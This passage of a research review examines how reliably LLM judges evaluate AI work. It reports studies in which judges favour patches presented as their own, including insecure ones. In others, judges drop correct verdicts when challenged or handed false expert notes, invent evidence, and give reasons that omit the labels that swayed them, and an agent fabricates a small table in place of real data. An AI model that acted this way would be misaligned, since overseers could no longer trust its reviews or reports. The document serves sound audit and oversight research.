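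They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own patches in the baseline, where it rated them in a new conversation. When the conversation presented the patch as its own, it scored 0.92 if the patch was in its previous turn and 0.89 if it rated the patch in the same response.

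GPT-5 would have had the same gaps in its knowledge in all three formats, so those gaps can't explain the difference. Most of the change came from higher ratings for faulty patches.

The bias also affected approvals. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in program files that led models to write insecure code, and kept only the insecure patches. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the judge's own. All models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, showed the bias in at least some settings. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce it.

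In new conversations, a model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to nobody. An audit that changes only the stated author would therefore miss most of the bias.

An experiment on question answering also suggests that a model is less likely to change an earlier answer when it can see that answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, had Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city. Gemma then received advice from a second, fictitious model and answered again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first one was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and Gemma received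 no advice, it never changed its answer.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss the effect

Developers often test a judge on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. Even if they put these examples in the judge's own turn, they could still find no bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them, its AUROC was 0.99 in both formats. A developer who relied on that test would conclude that a coding agent can safely review its work in the same conversation, and might set an approval cut-off that lets through far more faulty patches when the agent rates its own.

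Khullar and colleagues had several models rate patches written by themselves and by one another. The ratings rose most when the author and the judge were the same model, which suggests that models recognise their own output. A judge may also notice that a patch placed in its own turn doesn't look like its work. Fixed examples can still reveal the bias, since some models also gave lower risk ratings to scripted actions they had not chosen.

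A realistic test has these steps:

1. Have the judge model do the task in the way it will in practice, and keep the conversation.
2. Ask it to rate the result in that conversation.
3. Copy the result and the information needed to assess it into a new conversation, and ask the same question.
4. Check independently whether the work is good, and compare the ratings separately for good and bad work.

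The third step is also the remedy. It costs more because the provider can't reuse the computation from the first conversation. The figures may not apply to long working sessions, because Khullar and colleagues mostly tested single actions.

### Asking a judge to reconsider its verdict

Judges can also give up a verdict too easily. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each chose the better answer in 100 pairs. Running the same prompt again changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and neutrally asking the judges to reconsider changed none. Arguing for the rejected answer changed 49%. The most effective challenge, claiming that experts disagreed, changed 74%.

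A good judge would change its wrong verdicts far more often than its right ones. These judges changed 54% of the verdicts that disagreed with human preferences and 45% of those that agreed, so their changes were barely better than chance. Dutta and Moharir report that 64% of the changes were harmful. That is mostly because about two thirds of the original verdicts had been right.

In another version, the researchers chose which answer to argue for regardless of the judge's verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, and the judges moved away from the answer being argued for about as often as toward it. They seem to have reacted to being challenged, whichever answer the challenge supported. The results of the two versions are hard to reconcile, because the figures for the second imply that only about 18% of verdicts changed when the argument opposed the judge, compared with 49% in the first.

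*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine newer judges on safety, toxicity, political answers and the detection of AI-written text. Re-running the prompt or changing it trivially altered 2% to 9% of their verdicts. A single scripted challenge changed an average of 32% of GPT-5's verdicts and 26% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. When another language model argued with the judges for up to ten turns and adapted its arguments, they changed between 62% and 91% of their verdicts. A judge that gives the same verdict when re-run may still change it when challenged. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable judge under re-runs and slight prompt changes, but it was among the easiest to move with repeated challenges.

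The researchers had deliberately selected borderline cases. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the rate at which scripted challenges changed verdicts was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the adaptive opponent changed verdicts just as often.

Reasoning may help judges keep their verdicts when challenged. The three of the nine judges that reasoned before answering (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1) kept about 80% of their verdicts on average across all types of challenge. The other six kept between 42% and 70%, including Grok 4.1 without reasoning, which kept 65%. Since the study left reasoning off for the OpenAI and Claude judges, its ranking of models may not apply to the way people use them.

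*Jagged Judges* concludes that pressure usually makes judges less accurate, because 56% to 70% of the changes moved away from the correct verdict. But if 60% of a judge's yes/no verdicts are right, about 60% of random changes will also move away from the correct verdict. The figures show that the judges reconsidered poorly, but not that pressure changed correct verdicts more often than wrong ones. To test that, an auditor would need separate rates of change for right and wrong verdicts, as in the study by Dutta and Moharir.

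Most judges give one verdict and receive no objections, so this weakness matters mainly where someone can appeal. For example, an automated moderation system might let a user's own AI model argue against a ban.

Kumaran and colleagues found both kinds of error in the same models. Gemma tended to keep its earlier answer when that answer was visible, but it also gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule would justify from the adviser's stated accuracy. A judge could therefore stick with its own work too often when nobody objects, and still abandon it too easily when somebody does.

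### A reviewer's note and a judge that can check

An agentic judge can check the work itself, which should make it harder to mislead. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune* with four judges and five datasets of completed tasks, which included repairing software, changing databases, arranging files and answering questions from the web. The judge could read the record of the agent's actions, inspect the result and run its own checks. The correct verdicts came from automatic tests or other fixed checks.

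Each judge first assessed each task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed the task three more times with a one-sentence note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict "with confidence". The note was therefore false whenever the majority verdict was right, and it overturned up to about 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

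| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |

Opus was the most accurate judge without a note, but false notes overturned the largest share of its correct verdicts. The share also varied greatly between datasets. False notes overturned only 3% of Sonnet's correct verdicts on one set of software repairs, though another copy of Sonnet had made those repairs. On database tasks, they overturned 36 of Qwen's 47 correct verdicts (77%).

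All four judges accepted true notes more often than false ones, so the evidence still influenced them. About three quarters of the notes were false, because each one contradicted the judge and the judges were right about three times in four. A real reviewer, by contrast, would usually be right and would often agree with the judge. A judge may reasonably give such a reviewer some weight, but not after a decisive check has shown that the reviewer is wrong.

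Taking the majority of three runs reduces random variation but doesn't remove it. Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict on a difficult task in 80% of runs. A new majority of three would then be wrong about 10% of the time, even without a note. This matters little for Opus's 38%, but more for a weaker note, in which someone admitted having "only skimmed" the work, which overturned 8% of correct verdicts. A second set of three runs without a note would have shown how many of those changes were noise.

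### Which notes have the most effect

To compare wordings, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet records of failed tasks and a list of seven or nine possible error types, and Sonnet marked which were present. They then added a note attributing every type on the list to the agent, and measured the share of previously unmarked types that Sonnet now marked as present.

| What varied | Wording or position | Share newly marked |
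|---|---|---|
| Claim or request | States that the errors are present | 65% |
| | Says they were flagged and need checking | 22% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | No source | 62% |
| | Another LLM judge | 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |
| Position | Judge's main instructions | 77% |
| | User's message after the record | 66% |
| | One of the assistant's turns after the record | 43% |

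People who pass on an earlier reviewer's suspicions can therefore reduce the suspicions' influence on the judge by asking it to check them instead of stating them as facts. Nobody had established which types of error were present, so some of the newly marked ones may have been real. The comparison also covers only one judge.

On four of the five datasets, a note falsely reporting failure overturned more correct verdicts than one falsely reporting success. On database tasks, the figures were 61% and 34%. Software repairs were the exception, at 21% and 36%. Those records often contained passing tests, which Brown and colleagues suggest a judge may find hard to dismiss.

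### Three ways the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues compared the records of each judge's work with and without the note, and sorted the harmful flips into three types.

- Over-trust: the judge did similar checks and found the same facts, then changed its verdict to match the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had added all 200 customer records to a database correctly. It then failed the work and wrote that it deferred to the expert.
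- Hallucination: the judge invented evidence or a requirement. After confirming that nine files were in the right folders, one judge failed the work because the agent had supposedly used the wrong directory. Its own check had shown that the directory was the right one.
- Under-investigation: the judge searched less thoroughly and stopped when it found something that fitted the note. In one task, an agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but had made up a table of 12. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and noticed. With a note saying that the work was complete, it never looked at the real tables and gave the work 95 out of 100.

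Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's. The two open-weight judges, Qwen and GPT-OSS, more often failed in the other two ways.

Three language models, including Opus, did the sorting. As a check, three people independently classified 97 harmful flips. They attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The models agreed with the human majority on 74% of the flips, but chose hallucination 26 times, compared with 9 for the people. Over-trust therefore appears to be the most common failure whether people or models do the sorting, but hallucination is probably rarer than the main results suggest.

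Some cases of over-trust are less clear than the one with the database, because the judge read the same ambiguous facts more strictly when it had the note. In one such case, the note changed a verdict that was already close. An agent had called an erhu in the Metropolitan Museum a "huqin", the name of the family of instruments that includes the erhu. Sonnet accepted this answer in two of three runs without the note, but called it incorrect in every run with the note.

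### Whether more investigation leads to more flips

Brown and colleagues found that the Claude judges were more likely to make a harmful flip in runs where they took more turns to investigate. The correlation was 0.21 for Opus, 0.23 for Sonnet, and negative for Qwen and GPT-OSS. The researchers conclude that telling the Claude judges to look harder won't solve the problem.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers observed the number of turns and did not set it. A hard task takes longer to check and leaves more room for doubt, so it could cause both the extra turns and the flip. The note might also cause both, since a judge that finds no problem with the work but reads that an expert disagrees may keep looking for what the expert saw. The researchers also pooled the datasets, so the correlation could arise partly because some types of task take more turns and also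 make judges easier to mislead.

An auditor could settle this by randomly assigning the judge a low or high limit on checks for the same tasks, with and without the note. If more checks cause more harmful flips, the note will have a larger effect under the higher limit. An easier partial test is to compare tasks from the same dataset on which the judge took a similar number of turns without the note, since that number is a rough measure of difficulty.

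### Four remedies for a misleading note

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. The first was a single line telling the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and to reach its own conclusion. The second was a checklist that required the judge to cite an observed fact for each requirement. The third was a page of guidance drawn from the judge's past runs, with instructions such as to rerun the tests. The fourth was a second pass without tools, which overturned a "fail" if the judge had not cited a specific failure.

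| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line instruction | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist of evidence | 16% | 19% |
| Guidance from past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass on "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

Brown and colleagues stress that the best remedies also removed many helpful corrections. Whether the remedies are still worth using depends on how often the judge is initially right. Suppose it is right on 75 of 100 tasks, and every note contradicts its verdict. Without a remedy, the notes would turn about 13 or 14 correct verdicts wrong and fix 7 or 8 wrong ones, for a net loss of six. With the one-line instruction, they would turn about four wrong and fix three. The instruction is clearly worth adding in that case, but it could do harm if the notes were usually right.

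The lost corrections were also less valuable than they seem. Brown and colleagues found that only about a third of helpful flips came from a better investigation. In one, the judge found an archived copy of a web page it had been unable to open, which showed that the agent's claim was false. In 29% of helpful flips, the judge had simply adopted a note that happened to be right.

The one-line instruction and the guidance both mention earlier reviews, so they may be less effective against a hint in another form. It is safer to have the judge record its verdict before it sees the note. If the verdict and the note conflict, a person can look at the evidence from both. Sending the note back to the judge and asking it to think again would risk the reversals that Dutta and Moharir found. They suggest requiring the judge to identify a specific mistake in its first assessment before it may change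 the verdict, but they have not tested this.

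## Analysing the results of an audit

In this invented example, a judge compares 300 pairs of answers, each pair to a different question, and has to choose A or B. The auditor runs every prompt twice unchanged, then a third time with a label that favours answer B. In a second set of 300 pairs, the judge gives a verdict on each pair before and after an edit that reverses the correct verdict.

| What the auditor changed | Verdicts that changed |
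|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt again) | 18 of 300 (6%) |
| Added a label favouring B | 57 of 300 (19%): 48 towards B, 9 away |
| Edited the evidence | 132 of 300 (44%) |

The judge kept 243 verdicts when the label appeared, so its invariance is 243/300 = 0.81. It kept 282/300 = 0.94 when nothing changed. Its sensitivity is 132/300 = 0.44. The net shift towards B is (48 − 9)/300, or 13 percentage points.

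If the label had no effect, the run with the label would be just another re-run, and a changed verdict would be as likely to go from B to A as from A to B. The 57 changes would then behave like 57 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 48 to 9, in either direction, is

2 × [C(57,0) + C(57,1) + … + C(57,9)] / 2⁵⁷ ≈ 0.00000015,

where C(57,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 57. This probability is the p-value, and the calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* uses to compare two judges on the same cases. It already allows for random variation, because random changes go both ways equally often.

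The p-value doesn't give the size of the effect. With b changes towards B, c changes away and n cases, an approximate 95% interval for the net shift is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which here is 13 ± 4.7 points. The numbers allow this conclusion:

> Adding the label moved 48 of the judge's 300 verdicts towards B and 9 away from it, a net shift of 13 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 18). Running the same prompt again changed 6% of verdicts. In a separate set, the judge changed 44% of its verdicts after edits that reversed the correct verdict.

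A verdict can survive the label because the judge is following some other cue, such as length, so the results do not show that the judge bases 81% of its verdicts on the evidence. Its sensitivity of 0.44 suggests that it often misses the evidence.

### Correcting for random variation

Subtracting the re-run rate from the 19% leaves 13 points. This assumes that the judge is equally variable with and without the label, which the auditor should check by also running the labelled prompts twice. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, and ran each set at least twice. With the default instructions, 21.2% of outcomes changed on a re-run. When the judge returned only a verdict, without reasoning, 5.6% changed. Switching between those two sets of instructions changed 41.6% of outcomes. The excess over random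 variation is 20.5 points if the default re-run rate is subtracted, and 36.0 points if the verdict-only rate is subtracted.

Yorke subtracts the average of the two rates, 28.2 points. The expected excess is then the average of (p − q)² over all cases, where p and q are the judge's chances of picking B on a given case without and with the label. If the label raised the chance of B by 10 points on every case, the net shift would be 10 points but the excess would be only one. If it instead reversed 30 verdicts towards B and 30 away in 300 cases, the excess would be 20 points with no net shift. In the invented audit, the excess and the net shift are both 13 points, as one would expect if the label completely reversed some verdicts towards B and left the rest alone.

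When each prompt is run only a few times, random variation can also look like sensitivity to wording. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model identical prompts under different names, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per prompt, correcting for random variation changed the measured variation in verdicts between prompts from 0.041 to −0.005. On a different set of cases, Qwen looked more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 before the correction and less sensitive after it, because most of Qwen's apparent sensitivity was noise.

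A judge with a low re-run rate can still be sensitive to wording. Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0. Qwen's repeated verdicts became almost identical, but its corrected sensitivity to wording rose nearly fivefold. One explanation is that the model has a slight preference that varies with the wording, and removing the randomness turns that preference into a near-certain verdict.

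### How many repeats

Setting a judge's temperature to zero does not guarantee identical verdicts across runs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times at that setting, with the model version fixed. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Haiku's grades for scientific sentences were unsteady, so its low rate on Arena-Hard won't carry over to every task. A newer judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was fairly consistent on a different task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), it judged each of 774 reports by software agents eight times, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

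Two runs of each version are enough to correct an average for noise. Ayyagari recommends at least five for publishing a flip rate with a confidence interval. Settling individual cases can take more. *The Coin Flip Judge?* ran each of 29 comparisons 50 times with two small OpenAI models. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to have a 95% probability of matching the majority of all 50. The order of the answers varied randomly between runs, so some of the inconsistency may be position bias.

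Published rates also differ in definition. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports the share of runs that disagree with the majority verdict, which averaged 13.6%. The re-run rate, which counts disagreements between two runs, is larger.

### Why the case is the unit

An auditor who wants to learn how a judge behaves on new cases usually gains more from adding cases than from repeating runs. In the invented audit, unlimited re-runs would narrow the interval for the net shift from ±4.7 points to about ±3.8, assuming the labelled prompts were as variable as the others. Doubling the number of cases and running each version once would narrow it to ±3.3.

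Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same limit for models that write code. They ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems, and estimate that unlimited repeats would narrow the typical model's interval by only 14%. A given model either always solved or always failed most of the problems.

Twenty texts called thousands of times are therefore still 20 texts. Treating repeated calls as independent cases is an error that *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls pseudoreplication. The design effect measures how much it understates the variance:

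1 + (R − 1)ρ,

where R is the number of calls per text and ρ is the correlation between calls on the same text. With 500 calls on each of 20 texts and a ρ of 0.74, the typical value for Zhou and colleagues' models, the design effect is about 370. The 10,000 calls are worth about 27 verdicts on 27 different texts, and an interval that ignored this would be 19 times too narrow.

An auditor can fix this by averaging the calls for each case and analysing the averages, or by resampling whole cases with all their runs, as Yorke did. Test pairs made from the same source text also belong in the same group. Even then, 20 texts is a small sample. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. If the auditor only wants to know how the judge treats those particular 20 texts,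 though, the repeated calls do count towards the sample size, and the interval can be much narrower.

### Counting only verdicts that were right at first

Many studies count only the cases a judge got right without the cue. Suppose the invented judge was right on 240 of the 300 pairs, and that the label turned 30 right verdicts wrong and 27 wrong verdicts right. An auditor who looked only at the 240 would report that the label overturned 12.5% of correct verdicts, although accuracy across all 300 fell only from 80% to 79%. The 12.5% matters to someone whose good answer lost, while the change in accuracy is more relevant to someone who uses the average.

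Selecting only the verdicts that were right at first also makes noise look like harm. About half of the 18 changes on the plain re-run should go from right to wrong, so even without a cue, nine of the 240 verdicts, or nearly 4%, would seem to show harm. The auditor can avoid this by using one unlabelled run to select the cases and the other to measure the change. It is still best to report all four counts: right both times, wrong both times, right to wrong, and wrong to right.

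### Many cues and a plan made in advance

An auditor who tests 20 harmless cues at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Holm's correction prevents most of these. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* applied it to 18 comparisons between successive versions of a judge, and only two remained significant. The effect of the label in the invented audit would remain significant even after a correction for thousands of cues. The largest of many measured effects is still probably an overestimate, so the auditor should measure it again on new cases.

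Extra tests also come from choices other than the cue. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that language models make it easy to try many prompts, settings and ways of reading the output, and each one is another chance to find an effect. The auditor should therefore write down the cue, the comparison, the cases, the number of runs and the main statistic before seeing any results.

The plan also needs a rule for output that a program can't read as a verdict. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies were unreadable until a stricter output format fixed this. In an experiment with debating judges, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for A and did not record how many there were. It reports accuracy gains of up to 32 points after debate, but notes that some of the gain may come from counting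 unreadable replies this way.

Unplanned analyses are still worth reporting if the auditor labels them as exploratory. *Contract-Explicit Evaluation* (2026) reports a planned measurement of how often 17 judges disagreed on about 50,000 comparisons. It also reports, as an exploratory finding, that the disagreements were concentrated in the close comparisons.

### Showing that an effect is small

Suppose a second label changes 22 of the 300 verdicts, 12 towards B and 10 away. The p-value is 0.83, so the test detects no effect. That alone doesn't show that the label is harmless, because a test on ten cases would probably have detected no effect either.

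To show that the effect is small, the auditor must decide beforehand how large a shift would matter, then check that the confidence interval excludes shifts of that size in both directions. The usual choice is a 90% interval, which amounts to a 5% test on each side. Here it runs from −1.9 to 3.2 points, so the auditor can rule out a five-point shift but not a three-point one. With 900 cases and the same proportions, the interval would run from −0.8 to 2.2 points, and the auditor could rule out a three-point shift as well.

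### What an average conceals

When Yorke ran the default instructions again, the average score moved by about one point out of 100, even though a fifth of the outcomes changed. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge moved the average by 0.18 points and changed 38.3% of outcomes. Either judge would have given almost the same overall comparison of the two models, but using their individual verdicts as training labels would have produced quite different data.

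A re-run rate is an average across cases. A rate of 6% could mean that the judge gives its less common verdict about 3% of the time on every case, or that it gives each verdict half the time on 36 of the 300 cases and never changes on the other 264. Real judges seem closer to the second pattern. In Yorke's tests, a re-run changed 43% of the outcomes that had been exact ties and about 5% of those with a clear winner. The two models in *The Coin Flip Judge?* never changed their verdict on about a third of the questions, but on another 28% of questions they departed from the majority verdict in more than 20% of runs.

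### Whether one verdict can be certified

An obvious way to test whether a particular verdict is reliable is to reword its prompt many times and see whether the verdict holds. If it holds in all n trials, the lower bound on its stability is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk of error. With 100 trials and a 5% risk, the bound is 97%.

Stricter standards need more trials. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) required a lower bound of 99% with a risk of 0.5% but ran only 100 trials per example. Even a perfect record over 100 trials gives a lower bound of 94.8%, so no example could have passed. Reaching 99% would have taken at least 528 trials per example.

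Such a bound covers only the kinds of change the auditor tried. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), models classified what an automated checker can verify. GPT-4o hardly changed its answers when the researchers paraphrased the item, but it was the least stable model when they put neutral template text around the item instead.

A stable verdict can still be wrong, as *Jagged Judges* notes. *VERA* (2026) defines a verdict's reliability as the probability that it agrees with a verified reference, which may differ from the probability the judge gives its own answer. Measuring reliability in this sense requires a verified reference, which rewording cannot supply.

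Rewording can help decide which verdicts a person should check. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, October 2026) introduced SCUR, a risk score for individual decisions by a panel of judges. It combines three signals: how evenly the panel is divided, how far each judge's confidence departs from what the other judges' responses predict, and how much the probabilities move when the order of the answers or the rubric changes. SCUR can be computed without correct labels, but it requires the judges' token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

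On Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chat answers, the majority of a 17-judge panel disagreed with the human label on 34.3% of pairs. The rate was 19.5% in the half that SCUR rated safest, compared with 22.2% in the half rated safest by the best of four simpler scores. In one case, all the judges chose the answer that the human had rejected, and SCUR flagged it because the probabilities were unusually sensitive to order. SCUR also did slightly better than the other scores on two benchmarks that had no reworded prompts, so rewording explains only part of its advantage. Even allowing for debatable human labels, an error rate of one in five among the safest half is far too high to certify a verdict, and Ba and colleagues warn against treating a low score as a guarantee.

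### Why a panel is not independent confirmation

If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of them would be right about 90% of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation φ of 0.39. The effective number of independent votes among k judges is

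k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. However many judges one adds, the number can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, if the average correlation stays the same.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Weighting the votes by each judge's estimated reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

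Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings. But the level of disagreement among people explained only 7% to 14% of the gap on the main dataset.

Sampling the same judge several times gives even less independence. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between samples from Qwen3 judges on one benchmark. In the same paper, using five votes instead of one raised the smallest judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

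If a second judge agrees with the first, that doesn't show that the first judge's verdict rests on the evidence. If a label pushes several judges towards B, they will agree on B whether or not it is the better answer. Each judge needs its own runs with and without the label.

### Measuring dependence between judges

In April 2026, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, proposed two measures of dependence. Hard questions make all models fail together, so the first measure counts only joint failures beyond what difficulty predicts. For models i and j on T questions, it is

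(1/T) Σ aᵗ (YᵢYⱼ − pᵢpⱼ),

where, for each question, Y is 1 if the model fails, p is its predicted chance of failing at that difficulty, and a is the share of other models that succeed. The exponent t sets how much extra weight easy questions get. The other measure checks whether two models that both fail a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong option more often than its popularity would predict.

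Kuai and colleagues estimated both measures for 18 models from six families on biology and psychology questions. They then had three of the models judge answers to law and business questions. Judges tended to be worse at approving only correct answers when they were more dependent on the model being judged. The correlations for the two measures were 0.51 and 0.52. On maths problems, they were 0.44 and 0.46.

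These correlations may not reflect favouritism. The study compares the share of one model's approved answers that are correct with the judge's overall share, but the model's share depends on how often that model is right. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. Then 92% of approved answers are correct for a model that is right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for a model that is right half the time. The maths result for joint failures was also significant at only one of the six exponents tried, the one used for the headline figure.

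The study also used its measures to weight the three judges' votes, giving less weight to a judge that depended on the other judges or on the model being judged. Accuracy rose from 84.7% with a simple majority to 88.2%. But weighting by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so nearly all of the gain came from giving the better judges more weight. The method assumes that independent models fail independently on questions of equal difficulty, and it estimates difficulty from the other models' failures. It needs questions with checkable answers, and it can't show why two models depend on each other.

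### Weighting judges by their response to edits

It is impossible to tell from agreement alone whether judges all recognise quality or all favour long answers. Shin and Sala prove this for a simple model in which each judge's score is a mixture of quality and one shared cue, such as length. Swapping quality and the cue in the model can leave the distribution of scores unchanged, so even unlimited data would not identify which is which.

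VoirDire (November 2026) uses test pairs to decide how much weight to give each judge's scores. It edits an answer's formatting, length or presentation while trying to keep the quality fixed, and records how all the judges' scores move. It then reduces the patterns of movement that the edits produced, and chooses weights that keep the combined score varying between answers but make it respond little to the edits. A judge whose scores vary at random also tends to get less weight, because the method doesn't separate noise from a reaction to the edits.

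Shin and Sala tested the method on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small open-weight judges, using 32 pairs for each type of edit. Compared with the best existing method on each dataset, it reduced the average error of numerical scores by 7.4% on average and by up to 26.8%. It raised accuracy on choices and yes/no verdicts by 2.2 points on average and by up to 5.3. It did slightly worse on one dataset. The main comparison doesn't include the best single judge, which usually beat the panel in Kohli's tests.

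The method relies on clean edits with a clear effect. It also treats any remaining variation as quality, so a cue that nobody thought to edit could still dominate the weights. Choosing the edits and tuning the method require correct labels, though making the pairs does not.

### What an audit report should contain

- The judge model and version, its settings, the full prompt, the criterion and the dates of the runs.
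- The number and source of the cases, which of them share a source text, and how people or programs established the correct verdicts.
- Examples of every type of edit, with the number discarded and the reasons.
- The number of ties and unreadable replies, and the rule for handling them.
- The number of runs and the re-run rate for each version of the prompt.
- For each cue, the verdicts that moved in each direction and between right and wrong, with an interval that treats the case as the unit.
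- Sensitivity for each type of evidence edit, next to invariance at the same cut-off.
- Every cue tested, including those with no detectable effect, the correction for multiple tests, and which analyses the auditor planned in advance.
- For a panel, each judge's own results and the correlation between their errors.
- The individual verdicts, so that others can repeat the analysis.

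## Whether the judge's explanation shows what moved it

Most LLM judges give reasons for their verdicts, and reading those reasons takes much less work than building test pairs. An auditor could rely on the reasons if judges named whatever had influenced their verdicts. Researchers test whether judges do this by adding a cue to the input, measuring how far the verdicts shift, and counting how many of the reasons mention the cue.

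### Labels that judges follow without naming them

Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment with invented dates also tested a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and included short stories from the LitBench dataset. Other labels attributed each text to a human, an expert, an LLM or an unknown source. For each pair of labels, the table shows how many percentage points more often a judge picked the first text when it had the first label named than when the labels were swapped. Each figure comes from 100 pairs of texts.

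| Labels | Material | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 1950 | ELI5 | 30 | 16 |
| 2025, 1950 | LitBench | 16 | 4 |
| Human, LLM | ELI5 | 4 | 6 |
| Human, LLM | LitBench | 16 | 22 |
| Human, unknown | ELI5 | 7 | 3 |
| Human, unknown | LitBench | 14 | 6 |

On ELI5, GPT-4o also favoured "expert" over "unknown" by 18 points. Shifts below six points could be chance, because even five changed verdicts all going the same way would give a p-value of 0.06. The judges never mentioned a label in their reasons and instead praised the clarity, fluency or completeness of the text they had picked.

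The prompt partly explains this. The judge had to give its verdict before its reason, so the written reason could not have produced the verdict. It also had to say why the chosen text was better, and a judge can do that correctly without mentioning what influenced its verdict.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompt with six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives some of the results for LitBench. Each cell gives the shift in percentage points, followed by the share of reasons that mentioned the label.

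| Judge | 2025, 1950 | Educated, uneducated | Human, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0% | 8 / 1.5% | 16 / 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1% | 19 / 3% | 7 / 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0% | 35 / 6.5% | 45 / 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5% | 74 / 13% | 25 / 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% | 25 / 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% | 11 / 0% |

Qwen's 74-point shift means that in at least 74 of the 100 pairs it picked whichever story had the "educated" label. Only 26 of its 200 reasons mentioned education, so in at least 48 pairs the verdict followed the label and neither reason mentioned education.

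On ELI5, Qwen and Gemma often mentioned the date label and were still swayed by it. They mentioned it in 57% and 46% of their reasons, and it shifted their verdicts by 32 and 37 points. The other four judges never mentioned the date. Qwen and Gemma also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% and 25% of their reasons, but it shifted their verdicts by only −3 and 0 points. These shifts are net figures, so some flips in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Even so, a mention is poor evidence that a label moved the verdict.

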